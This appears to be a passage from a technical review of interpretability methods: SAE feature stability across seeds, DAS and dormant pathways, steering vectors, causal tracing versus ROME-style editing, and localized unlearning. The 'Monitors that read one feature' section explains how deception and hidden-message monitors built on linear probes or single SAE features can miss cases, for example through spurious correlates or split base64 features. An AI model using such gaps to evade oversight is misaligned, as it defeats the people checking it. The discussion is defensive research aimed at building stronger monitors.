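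Some safety tools rely on a single direction. A monitor might raise an alarm when a model's activation along a "deception" direction is high, and a *steering vector* pushes the activation along a direction to change the model's behaviour. With these tools, the analyst has to choose what the parts are as well as which ones matter, so equally good explanations can also differ in the parts they use.

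### How a sparse autoencoder learns features

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions from a large sample of a model's activations. For an activation vector h, it computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)
ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z is a long list of numbers, most of them zero, ĥ is an attempt to rebuild h from that list, and σ is a function that sets many of the numbers to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to reduce

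‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·S(z)

The first term measures the error in rebuilding h, and S(z) is a penalty that grows as more entries of z become active. A popular variant, TopK, replaces the penalty with a rule that keeps only the k largest entries. Each entry of z is a *feature*, and the corresponding column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Researchers usually name a feature after the text that activates it.

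The matrices start with random values. The loss has many local optima (solutions that no small change improves), so different starting values can lead to different solutions.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each on the sixth MLP block of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed. Two SAEs can list the same features in different orders, so Paulo and Belrose paired the features one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors both gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

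Only 42% of the features were shared. Across nine runs, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight. In Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries, each with 131,000 features, had 30% of their features in common.

Some of the unshared features are easy to interpret. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, but its partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. An analyst who trained only the second SAE probably wouldn't have known that this feature could be found.

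Features in larger dictionaries tend to match less often across runs. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features with a match in another run fell from 91.8% in a dictionary of 512 features to 54.5% in one of 32,768, although the larger dictionary also allowed twice as many active features.

High agreement between training runs can also come from how the runs were set up. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports that 84% of features had a similarity of at least 0.9 to the feature at the same position in a second run. If the two runs had started from independent random values, matching features would be scattered across all 16,384 positions, so both runs probably began from the same dictionary.

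### Larger dictionaries do not settle the question

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' hope that a large enough SAE would find the model's true features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit splits into simpler ones).

To test completeness, they trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. They then added features from larger SAEs to smaller ones. If an added feature improves the reconstruction, the smaller SAE was missing information. In the SAE with 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the one with 768, including a feature that responded to the phrase "make sure".

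Researchers tested whether features can be broken into simpler ones by training another SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a large dictionary. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. But the parts explained only 55% of the variation in the original directions, so combinations of simpler features only partly account for the large dictionary's features.

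The sparsity penalty encourages such combinations. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and shape, needs two active features to describe a blue square, while a dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one. Both can reconstruct the activation perfectly. Leask and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the dictionary size that works best for the task.

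### When two feature sets describe the same subspace

Some disagreement between dictionaries is harmless. Suppose that two SAEs find different features in the same plane. Run A finds a1 = (1, 0) and a2 = (0, 1), while run B finds b1 = (1, 1)/√2 and b2 = (1, −1)/√2. Consider two activations in that plane:

| | Activation (3, 1) | Activation (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Component along a1 | 3 | 1 |
| Component along b1 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
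| After removing a1 | (0, 1) | (0, 3) |
| After removing b1 | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| After removing the whole plane | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

An engineer who removes the whole plane gets the same result from either run, so for this purpose the two feature sets are different descriptions of one subspace. But if the engineer uses a single feature, the result depends on the run. For example, a monitor that raises an alarm above 2 would flag only the first activation if it read a1, but both if it read b1.

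In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found evidence that this happens in practice. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing unstable features damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when the team removed four times as many unstable features because they were active less often. The unstable features differed from run to run, but the main directions they spanned in one run approximated those in another well.

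A synthetic test shows how this can arise. The team built activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of the features in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

In GPT-2, however, the unstable features have an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's 768 dimensions, far more than a plane. A random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of any vector's squared length on average, so the overlap is weaker evidence of shared structure than it would be for a plane. Overlap between entire dictionaries would be even weaker evidence, because thousands of features usually span the whole layer. It is more useful to check whether the few features relevant to one concept span the same small subspace in each run.

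### Raising agreement between runs

The type of SAE makes a large difference. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on the same layer, at similar levels of sparsity:

| Type | Variance explained | Features in at least 95% of runs | Features in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| HierarchicalTopK (trained at several sparsity levels) | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
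| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |

More training helped, but about 8% of TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Pooling features from several runs worked better. The team dropped near-duplicates, kept the features most likely to reappear and trained the result briefly. This gave a more stable dictionary that explained almost as much variance as the original. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of the instability to encoders and decoders that can change independently, and its training method raised agreement between seeds in Gemma 2 2B.

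*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, recommends reporting how stable features are across seeds, alongside reconstruction error. This would catch some failures that are easy to miss when features have plausible names. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, but many still received convincing automatic descriptions. Stability alone is not enough, though, because starting every run from the same dictionary would also raise it.

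### The dispute over dormant pathways

An analyst who already has a concept in mind can train a direction for it without a dictionary. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction v for which patching only the component along v changes the output as a change in the concept should. If p_A and p_B are the components of two activations along v, a unit vector, then patching from A into B gives

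patched activation = act_B + (p_A − p_B)·v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that such a patch can succeed through a route the model does not normally use. Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden values, h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, and outputs 2·h2 + h3, which equals x. Suppose the analyst patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1:

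| Direction patched | h1, h2, h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h1 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h3 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Diagonal between h1 and h2 | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

Patching along the diagonal works as well as patching h3, although patching h1 or h2 alone has no effect. h1 varies with the input but does not affect the output, while h2 can affect the output but is the same for every input. Patching along the diagonal uses the variation in h1 to change h2, activating what Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway.

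They found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Patching a DAS direction in the MLP block of layer 8 reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but patching the whole block increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the block's output weights map to zero, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same test, with its reduction falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

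In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, say that these directions are facts about the network's geometry and not illusions. Activations vary in ways that later weights ignore, so a genuine representation can include some of that variation. They also show that the removal test can reject h3, the obviously correct direction. Removing the part of h3 that the output weights ignore leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5.

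The value of 1.8 depends on leaving that vector shorter than unit length. Rescaling it to unit length, as the patching formula requires, gives 5, but the same procedure also gives 5 for the diagonal. The test therefore does not favour h3 over the diagonal, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the roles of the two directions. But they argue that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

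Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak because patching the MLP direction changed which name the model rated more likely in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a large shift toward the other name still matters when several components contribute to the same task.

The most informative result for someone planning an intervention may be that patching the whole block did not move the output towards the other answer. This makes the direction inside the block poor evidence that the block normally controls the behaviour, even though the direction can influence it.

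Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how a part can have a larger effect than the whole. Let Δ be the difference between two activations and w the gradient of the output score. Splitting Δ into the part along v and the rest gives, to a first approximation,

w·Δ = w·Δ_v + w·Δ_rest

The part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. In the GPT-2 example, the rest would have to contribute about −55%. DAS usually trains with a loss that keeps rewarding larger effects, so it tends to find such directions. In the last state before Qwen2.5-0.5B's output, one direction changed the answer three times as much as replacing the entire input did. Training the direction to match the effect of replacing the entire input removed most of the excess.

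If patching a direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state, that does not prove the direction is wrong. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine also had a larger effect than the whole stream, which scored 123.6%. A larger effect is not evidence of a better localization either, so analysts should report the effect of patching the whole state alongside the direction's effect.

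### Why unrestricted maps fit any algorithm

DAS looks for a concept in a linear part of the activation. A model might store the concept in a more complicated way, so an analyst could instead learn a non-linear *alignment map*, a reversible function that rewrites the activation as new variables. The analyst then tests a proposed algorithm with interchange interventions, swapping these variables instead of neurons.

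Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that almost any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it, if the map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables is unrestricted. They mainly assume that different inputs always produce different activations and that every output is reachable from each layer. Each activation therefore identifies its input, so a sufficiently complex map can compute the algorithm's variables from it and, when their values are swapped, choose an activation that produces the required answer. The match then reflects what the map computes and gives little information about the network.

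Such maps can also be learned in practice. On IOI, non-linear maps achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy in Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With linear maps, accuracy tracked the model's progress during training much more closely.

An analyst can make a match somewhat more informative by limiting the map to linear functions, comparing the result with a random network, or testing it on inputs unlike those used for training. The non-linear IOI map failed when the test sentences contained new names. Requiring linearity, however, could hide a concept stored non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no such causal variable was then known in a pretrained large language model, though small networks trained on artificial tasks had some. Even a perfect match may not help an editor, because agreement under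 interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable, as Zaghw and colleagues point out.

Linear maps can mislead as well. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a linear map that made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural, which is not a rule of English. This worked because the map connected a direction in the model that separates masculine from feminine subjects to another that controls the verb. The result extends the argument about dormant pathways to cases where both directions can be active in normal use.

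A more plausible algorithm gave the same kind of result. In Llama 3.1 8B, a map seemed to find the variable for carrying a one in two-digit addition. But removing the two dimensions it used lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, about as much as removing two random dimensions. Other parts of the model may have compensated, so the team also compared the direction that separated the inputs with the direction that changed the answer. The two were perpendicular, whereas they could line up for a genuine rule, subject-verb number agreement.

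### Steering vectors that have the same effect

To make a steering vector v, researchers often subtract a model's average activation on prompts without a trait from its average on prompts with it. They then add a multiple of this vector, αv, to the activation while the model runs. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that a model's behaviour does not determine a unique steering vector. To a first approximation, steering changes the output scores by αJv, where J is the matrix of the scores' gradients with respect to the activation. If J·v0 = 0, then v and v + v0 have approximately the same effect.

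The algebra is right, but J changes with the prompt, so v0 has to satisfy the condition for every prompt. A language model also has many more output scores than activation dimensions, so an exact v0 may not exist. Venkatesh and Kurapath's evidence that many exist is their finding that activations in Llama 3.1 8B varied appreciably in only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. But a dimension that varies little can still affect the output, as h2 did in the toy network.

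Their experiments support the weaker claim that different vectors can have similar effects on a trait but not on everything else. When they added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for traits such as formality, automatic classifiers gave the resulting text similar scores, but the models' raw output scores changed. For formality in Qwen2.5-3B, steering moved the raw output scores by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by a further 40.9.

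Either vector may be good enough for an engineer who only wants more formal text. But steering a model away from deception also requires knowing what else each vector changes, which a classifier for the target trait won't measure.

### Monitors that read one feature

Unlike a steering vector, a monitor only has to read the activation, so it can use a direction that has no influence on the output. The direction for the subject's gender in *Parasite Features* would make a good gender detector, even though it doesn't affect the verb.

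A monitor's direction may track something that only happened to accompany its target in the training data. Many monitors are *linear probes*, which classify by computing a weighted sum of activations. Suppose every deceptive answer in the training data was long and every honest one was short. A probe for deception and a probe for length would be equally accurate on that data, like the two lending models, but only the first would detect a short lie. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) finds that a probe's error in a new context depends on how closely the concept's direction there matches its direction in the training context. Testing the probe only in the training context cannot reveal a mismatch.

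SAE features can leave another kind of gap, in which one feature covers only part of a concept. Leask and colleagues describe a case from earlier work in which a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, split into three in a larger dictionary, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. A monitor for hidden messages that used only one of these features would miss text covered by the others. Paulo and Belrose mention a related problem, in which a general feature such as "starts with the letter L" stays inactive on "lion" because a more specific feature activates instead. A general deception feature could similarly stay inactive on types of deception for which the dictionary has a separate feature.

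It would therefore be safer to build the monitor from a group of related features, or from the subspace they span, and to repeat this with several seeds. Cases where the resulting monitors disagree are good candidates for human review and new training data, since the existing data did not determine the answer.

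## Editing a fact: whether the located layer is the right one to change

Editing changes a model's weights, unlike monitors and steering vectors. For example, an edit can make a model that used to place the Space Needle in Seattle place it in Paris from then on. Many editing methods use *locate-then-edit*, which means finding the layer that seems to hold the fact and overwriting the fact there. Editing is a good test of whether a localization helps, because researchers can make the same edit at every other layer and compare the results.

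### Tracing and rewriting one fact

Both halves of the plan come from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). The first half is *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching. The model normally completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". When the researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", the model usually stops giving that answer. They then restore one state from the run without noise, at one layer and one token, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

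*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one state raised the probability to 0.46, that state's tracing effect would be about 50%.

Meng and colleagues averaged the effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Apart from states just before the answer, the largest effects came from middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. MLP blocks contributed much more there than attention did. They concluded that these MLP blocks recall facts about the subject.

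Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes one matrix in one MLP block. The block first turns its input into a list of neuron activations, k, and a matrix W then turns k into the block's output, Wk. ROME treats W as a lookup table, with k as the key and Wk as the value. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it finds the key k* that the model produces at the end of "Space Needle". It then uses gradient descent to find an output v* that would make the model answer "Paris", and changes W so that k* leads to v*:

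W_new = W + (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Here C summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying W_new by k* gives Wk* + (v* − Wk*), which is v*. For any other key k, the output moves by s·(v* − Wk*), where

s = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

If another tower's key had an s of 0.2, its output would receive a fifth of the change, so an edit can also affect similar subjects.

The search for v* accepts any output that leads the later layers to "Paris", without using information about where the model stores "Seattle". An edit could therefore work by overriding the old fact instead of replacing it.

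In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one on all the edited prompts and on 96.4% of paraphrases. When Meng and colleagues tried other layers and tokens, edits generalized best when made in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, which they took as confirmation of the tracing results. But they conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at one of those layers is weak evidence of which one held the fact before.

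### Whether tracing predicts where an edit works

Tracing and editing results matched on average, and Hase and colleagues tested whether they also matched for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers. Their *rewrite score* is the rise in the false answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible rise. If the best layer for editing a fact is the one where tracing locates it, scores should be higher at layers where the tracing effect is larger.

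At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, so edits worked slightly less well on the facts that tracing placed there. At most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explains (R²):

| Used to predict the rewrite score | R² |
|---|---|
| Layer edited | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

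Once the layer is known, the tracing effect explains only another 0.1% of the variation. The result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second data set, and when the researchers located facts by setting activations to zero. It even held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

Inserting a false answer might be an unfair test, because tracing is meant to locate the true one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other kinds of edit. They made each kind with four methods: ROME, its successor MEMIT (which spreads an edit over several layers), fine-tuning (ordinary gradient training) of one layer, and fine-tuning of five layers. The ranges below cover all four methods.

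| Edit | Aim | R² from layer alone | Added by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original test) | Insert a false answer | 0.677–0.947 | 0.001–0.002 |
| Tracing Reversal | Insert the answer the model gives when the subject is noised | 0.067–0.751 | 0–0.015 |
| Fact Erasure | Make the true answer less likely | 0.643–0.925 | 0–0.003 |
| Fact Amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 0.383–0.905 | 0–0.011 |
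| Fact Forcing | Produce the true answer although the subject is noised | 0.345–0.697 | 0.003–0.032 |

The relationship is clearest for Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing adds about 3 percentage points. But Fact Forcing has little practical use, and it is almost the same task as tracing, since the goal of both is to recover the true answer from a noised subject. Tracing adds almost nothing for Fact Erasure, which is closer to what a safety team might want.

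Hase and colleagues suggest this explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. A successful edit at the traced layer is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored there, because the same edit would probably have worked at other layers. This resembles a behaviour with many removal sets, except that an edit also has to supply a new answer.

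### Other ways to read the result

Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing shows where a model carries information during a run, which may not be the right place to edit. A restored state contains everything that earlier layers have written to the residual stream, so a large effect at layer 15 shows that the information has arrived by then, but not which weights supplied it. Meng and colleagues partly addressed this by freezing the MLP outputs at their noised values, which removed most of the effect of restoring early states. This is good evidence that MLP blocks matter on average, but it doesn't identify the layer that stores a particular fact.

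Tracing also changes a temporary state on a damaged input, whereas an edit changes weights that act on every normal input. This difference probably matters, because the relationship was clearest when Fact Forcing used the damaged input. But tracing still explained only about 3% more of the variation, so the difference is unlikely to be the main reason.

A more serious concern is that nearly all the edits worked. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. That leaves little variation for tracing to predict, and the layer's R² of 0.947 probably reflects mainly the gap between the last layer and the rest. Paraphrases are a fairer test because success on them varied more. On paraphrases, the layer alone explained 27.9% of the variation in ROME's scores, and adding tracing raised this to only 30.3%. The high success rate therefore makes the layer look more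 important than it is, but it doesn't explain why tracing predicts so little.

### Whether a successful edit confirms a location

Researchers often treat a successful edit as evidence that they found the right place. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this inference by trying to make Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, more truthful. They trained a linear probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones, and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. Adding a "truthful" direction to these heads made the model's answers more truthful. The same procedure on 16 randomly chosen heads, repeated 16 times, worked much less well.

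This apparently successful control was biased because the procedure computed each direction from the same activations as the probes, so it was likely to produce a poor direction wherever the probe was poor. Wang and Veitch then used pairs of true and false answers to train the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With these stronger edits, editing the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training without restricting which heads to edit, and editing random sets often worked just as well.

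They also trained edits on 24 random heads, one at a time. Edits to five of them worked as well as unrestricted training, and none of the five heads had an accurate probe. If the sample is typical, about 200 of the model's heads would work, though 24 heads are too few for a precise estimate.

A trained edit can probably write a new behaviour into a head that had nothing to do with truthfulness before. This applies equally to the 16 selected heads, so a successful edit there doesn't show that truthfulness was located in them. The selected heads did keep a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may still be special in some way.

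### Newer models and editors

Some recent editing methods still start with tracing. *Moir* (2026) uses it to choose a range of layers for each model, and reports that instruction tuning moved the peak in Qwen3 from layer 8 to layer 14. A layer chosen for a base model may therefore be a poor one to edit in the chat model built on it.

The traced layer can also depend on the prompt's wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced "The Space Needle is located in downtown" to layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, but "You can find the Space Needle in downtown" to layer 14. Three prompts about the Eiffel Tower led to layers 12, 16 and 20. These are a few hand-picked examples, but they show that tracing one prompt may not be enough to choose a layer.

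Benz and colleagues also examined how an edited answer develops inside the model by reading the residual stream after each layer as if it were the final output. For "Elon Musk was born in", the unedited model first ranked "South" (the start of "South Africa") top at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" was already top at layer 24. In this case, the edit seems to have added a new route to an answer instead of changing what the old route retrieved.

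Averaged over many facts, tracing can be a better guide, but this depends on the model. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in blanks over several steps instead of writing from left to right. They chose which layers to edit by trying them, and compared tracing effects with edit success at every group of four adjacent layers. The rank correlation was 0.98 in one model, LLaDA, but only 0.33 in another, Dream, where edits kept working in later layers after the tracing effect had faded. Two other localization methods agreed closely with tracing in both models, so agreement between localization methods doesn't show that they have found the best layers to edit.

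Even perfectly localizing each fact might improve editing only a little. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) tried every layer for every fact with R-ROME, a more stable version of ROME, and compared the best layer for each fact with one fixed layer for a whole data set. Across three models and five data sets, choosing the layer separately for each fact raised success on the edited prompt by at most 8 percentage points, and usually by less than 3.

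Fine-tuning can also succeed at many sites. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B on 1,000 facts at 160 sites (five choices of weights in each of 32 layers). Success on the edited prompts was almost perfect at nearly every site.

### Differences beyond the edited prompt

Sites that do equally well on the edited prompt can perform differently on other tests. Datta and colleagues compared layers chosen by tracing, at random, and by a gradient method that favours layers where the gradients for the old and new answers point in similar directions. The table below gives results for one set of questions. The last column shows success on the edited prompts after ten edits in a row.

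| Model | Layer chosen by | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Unrelated answers unchanged | After ten edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Tracing | 97% | 75% | 96% | 51% |
| | Chance | 85% | 59% | 97% | – |
| | Gradients | 99% | 82% | 95% | 83% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Tracing | 96% | 89% | 99% | 97% |
| | Chance | 96% | 81% | 99% | – |
| | Gradients | 96% | 90% | 99% | 97% |
| Gemma3-12B | Tracing | 86% | 70% | 94% | 65% |
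| | Chance | 82% | 77% | 80% | – |
| | Gradients | 95% | 88% | 77% | 49% |

In LLaMA2-7B, all three choices succeed on 96% of edited prompts, but the random layers score 8 points lower than the traced layer on paraphrases, so tracing has some value as a rough guide. In Gemma3-12B, however, random layers score higher than the traced one on paraphrases. The random results average only three layers per model, so small differences are weak evidence.

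Anyone editing a model also has to decide which outcomes matter most. In Gemma3-12B, editing the layer chosen by the gradient method worked much better than editing the traced layer on the edited prompt and on paraphrases, but it changed 23% of unrelated answers, compared with 6% for the traced layer. When Datta and colleagues tested every layer of that model on these questions, layer 18 was best for the edited prompt, layer 40 for paraphrases, layer 11 for leaving unrelated answers alone, and layer 22 for questions that need a further step of reasoning.

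A layer can also seem safe to edit because edits there are weak. In GPT-2 XL, editing the last layer preserved other answers best on all five data sets, but in GPT-J, ROME worked least well at the last layer. Park and Jo also found that edits to the layers with the fewest side effects tended to be too weak.

Fine-tuning involves a similar trade-off. Yang and colleagues found that tuning early layers worked best on paraphrases, while tuning later layers better preserved the model's general abilities, such as mathematics and translation. They prioritized general abilities and chose layer 22 for LLaMA3-8B, but layer 6 for Qwen2.5-7B. Hase and colleagues found that editing later layers also did less damage to the model's other knowledge about the subject.

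In GPT-J, though, the choice of layer accounted for only about 1% of the variation in one side effect, how much ROME changed answers about similar subjects. The editing method may matter more. On LLaMA-2-13B, *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports 98.7% success for ROME and 99.3% for a method that edits selected neurons. But on one test of whether other facts stay unchanged, ROME scored 48.0% and the neuron method 94.9%. The two methods differ in both where and how they edit, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to location.

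#### Facts used in a chain of reasoning

Suppose someone edits a model to say that the Burj Khalifa is in Spain, then asks it where the tallest building in the world is. The model has to identify the building as the Burj Khalifa before it can look up the location. If it does so at layer 12 and the edit is at layer 6, the computation has already passed the edited layer. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) finds that models retrieve a fact from shallow MLP layers when the prompt names the subject, but from deeper ones when the fact is a later step in a chain. Tracing only prompts that name the subject would miss the deeper layers.

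*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) inserts copies of the same fact in layers 5 to 20, which gives the model several chances to retrieve it. This also changes more weights, so an editor should check for more side effects. Moving a single edit to a better layer is unlikely to be enough. In the experiments by Datta and colleagues, the edited fact carried over to questions that needed a further step only 45% to 60% of the time, however they chose the layer.

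#### Repeated edits

The choice of layer can matter more as edits accumulate. In GPT-2 XL, the traced layer and the gradient method's layer were 2 points apart after one edit but 32 points apart after ten. In Gemma3-12B, the gradient method's layer was ahead after one edit and behind after ten. Each sequence contained only ten facts, so two or three failures could account for much of these gaps. The gaps are still a good reason to test a layer with as many successive edits as are planned.

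The training procedure can matter more than the site. Many editing studies fine-tune a model on one fact until the edit succeeds, then move to the next. Using one such method on LLaMA3-8B, Yang and colleagues found that 75.3% of 1,000 edits still worked at the end. When they instead cycled through all the facts several times, 99.7% did. Comparisons of sites should therefore use the same procedure at each one.

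### What an editor should check

The most direct check is to try editing other layers. The editor should choose the layer on one set of facts and test it on another, since the best of many layers will look better than it is on the facts used to choose it. Datta and colleagues used about 10% of their facts to choose a layer, and it usually did nearly as well on the rest as the best layer there. In some of their experiments, trying every layer took about as long as tracing. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) chooses layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B by tracing but also compares eight ranges of layers on the same 1,000 facts.

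An editor who claims that the located site is special also needs to compare it with random sites of the same size, such as the same number of heads or layers. Wang and Veitch showed that the edit has to be optimized equally well at each site. With 19 random sites, a located site that is no better than the others still has a 1 in 20 chance of coming first. If the located site doesn't stand out, it may still be a good place to edit, but the edit's success is not evidence that the fact was stored there.

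Finally, the editor should test paraphrases, similar subjects, other facts about the same subject, general abilities, and questions that use the edited fact as a first or later step. Sites should be compared at similar levels of edit success, so that a weak edit doesn't rank higher just because it changes little. Longer answers need a separate test. In LLaDA, Park and Jo's edits produced the complete new answer 59.5% of the time for two-token answers, but only 26.5% of the time for four-token answers. They substantially improved these results at the same location by training the edit on partly completed answers too.

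## Unlearning: whether changing the right parameters matters

Unlearning has a stricter aim than editing. Someone who edits a model to place the Space Needle in Paris may not care whether "Seattle" is still stored somewhere, as long as the model answers "Paris". But if a company promises to remove someone's phone number from a model, stopping the model from giving the number may not be enough, because anyone with access to the weights could train the model further and perhaps recover the number. The location of a change could therefore matter more for unlearning than for editing.

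### What unlearning trains a model to do

An unlearning task starts with two sets of examples. The *forget set* contains what the model should lose, and the *retain set* contains what it should keep. The two can contain closely related information. In an example from *To Forget or Not?* (Tian, Liang and colleagues, 2024), a model should forget where J.K. Rowling lives but still know her best-known work.

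Most methods fine-tune the model to reduce

ℓ_f + λ·ℓ_r

Here ℓ_r is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, λ sets how much retention counts, and ℓ_f is a loss that falls as the model forgets. Methods differ mainly in their choice of ℓ_f:

- *Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training and pushes down the log-probability of the answers in the forget set. Combined with ordinary training on the retain set, it becomes *gradient difference* (GradDiff).
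- *Negative preference optimization* (NPO) also pushes those answers down, but less and less as they become unlikely.
- *Preference optimization* (PO) trains the model to give a reply such as "I don't know" instead. A variant, DPO, trains it to prefer that reply to the old answer.
- *RMU* pushes the model's internal state on forget-set text towards a fixed random direction.

The NPO loss for an answer is (2/β)·log(1 + r^β), where r is the answer's current probability divided by its probability in the original model, and β is a constant. With β = 0.5, the loss is 2.77 at the start, 0.38 when the answer is a hundred times less likely, and 0.04 when it is ten thousand times less likely. The second hundredfold cut therefore lowers the loss much less than the first. With gradient ascent, both cuts lower the loss equally, so training keeps reducing the answer's probability after the model has forgotten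 it, which can ruin the model. SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO, drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for the length of the answer.

### How MemFlex and WAGLE choose parameters

Localized unlearning uses the same objectives but lets training change only some of the weights, in the hope of preserving knowledge stored in the others.

Tian and colleagues' method, MemFlex, compares two gradients for each module. To compute the forget gradient, it replaces the answers in the forget set with random ones and averages the resulting gradient over five repetitions. It computes the retain gradient in the same way from the retain set. It then selects modules where the forget gradient is large and points in a sufficiently different direction from the retain gradient. A large forget gradient suggests that the module needs to change, and a different direction suggests that changing it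 will do little harm to retained knowledge.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, score individual weights. For weight i, the score is

S_i = θ_i·g_f,i − (1/γ)·g_r,i·g_f,i

where θ_i is the weight's value, g_f,i and g_r,i are its gradients on the forget and retain losses, and γ is an estimate of how sharply the retain loss curves. The first term estimates how much the forget loss would change if the weight grew slightly. The second allows for the adjustment the model would have to make to keep its performance on the retain set. WAGLE then trains the weights whose scores are largest in size, whatever their sign.

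Jia and colleagues compared these weights with randomly chosen ones on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. With NPO, both versions forgot almost equally well (0.960 and 0.955, averaged over four measures), but WAGLE kept much more of the model's other knowledge (0.619 against 0.423). This difference may partly or wholly reflect when training stopped, because each version has only one result, from one stopping point. Once a model has forgotten nearly everything it was meant to forget, more training barely raises its forgetting score but can keep damaging its other knowledge, so the random version may have been trained further than necessary. With GradDiff and PO, WAGLE's average scores for forgetting and for keeping other knowledge were 0.004 to 0.04 higher.

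### Comparing located regions with random ones

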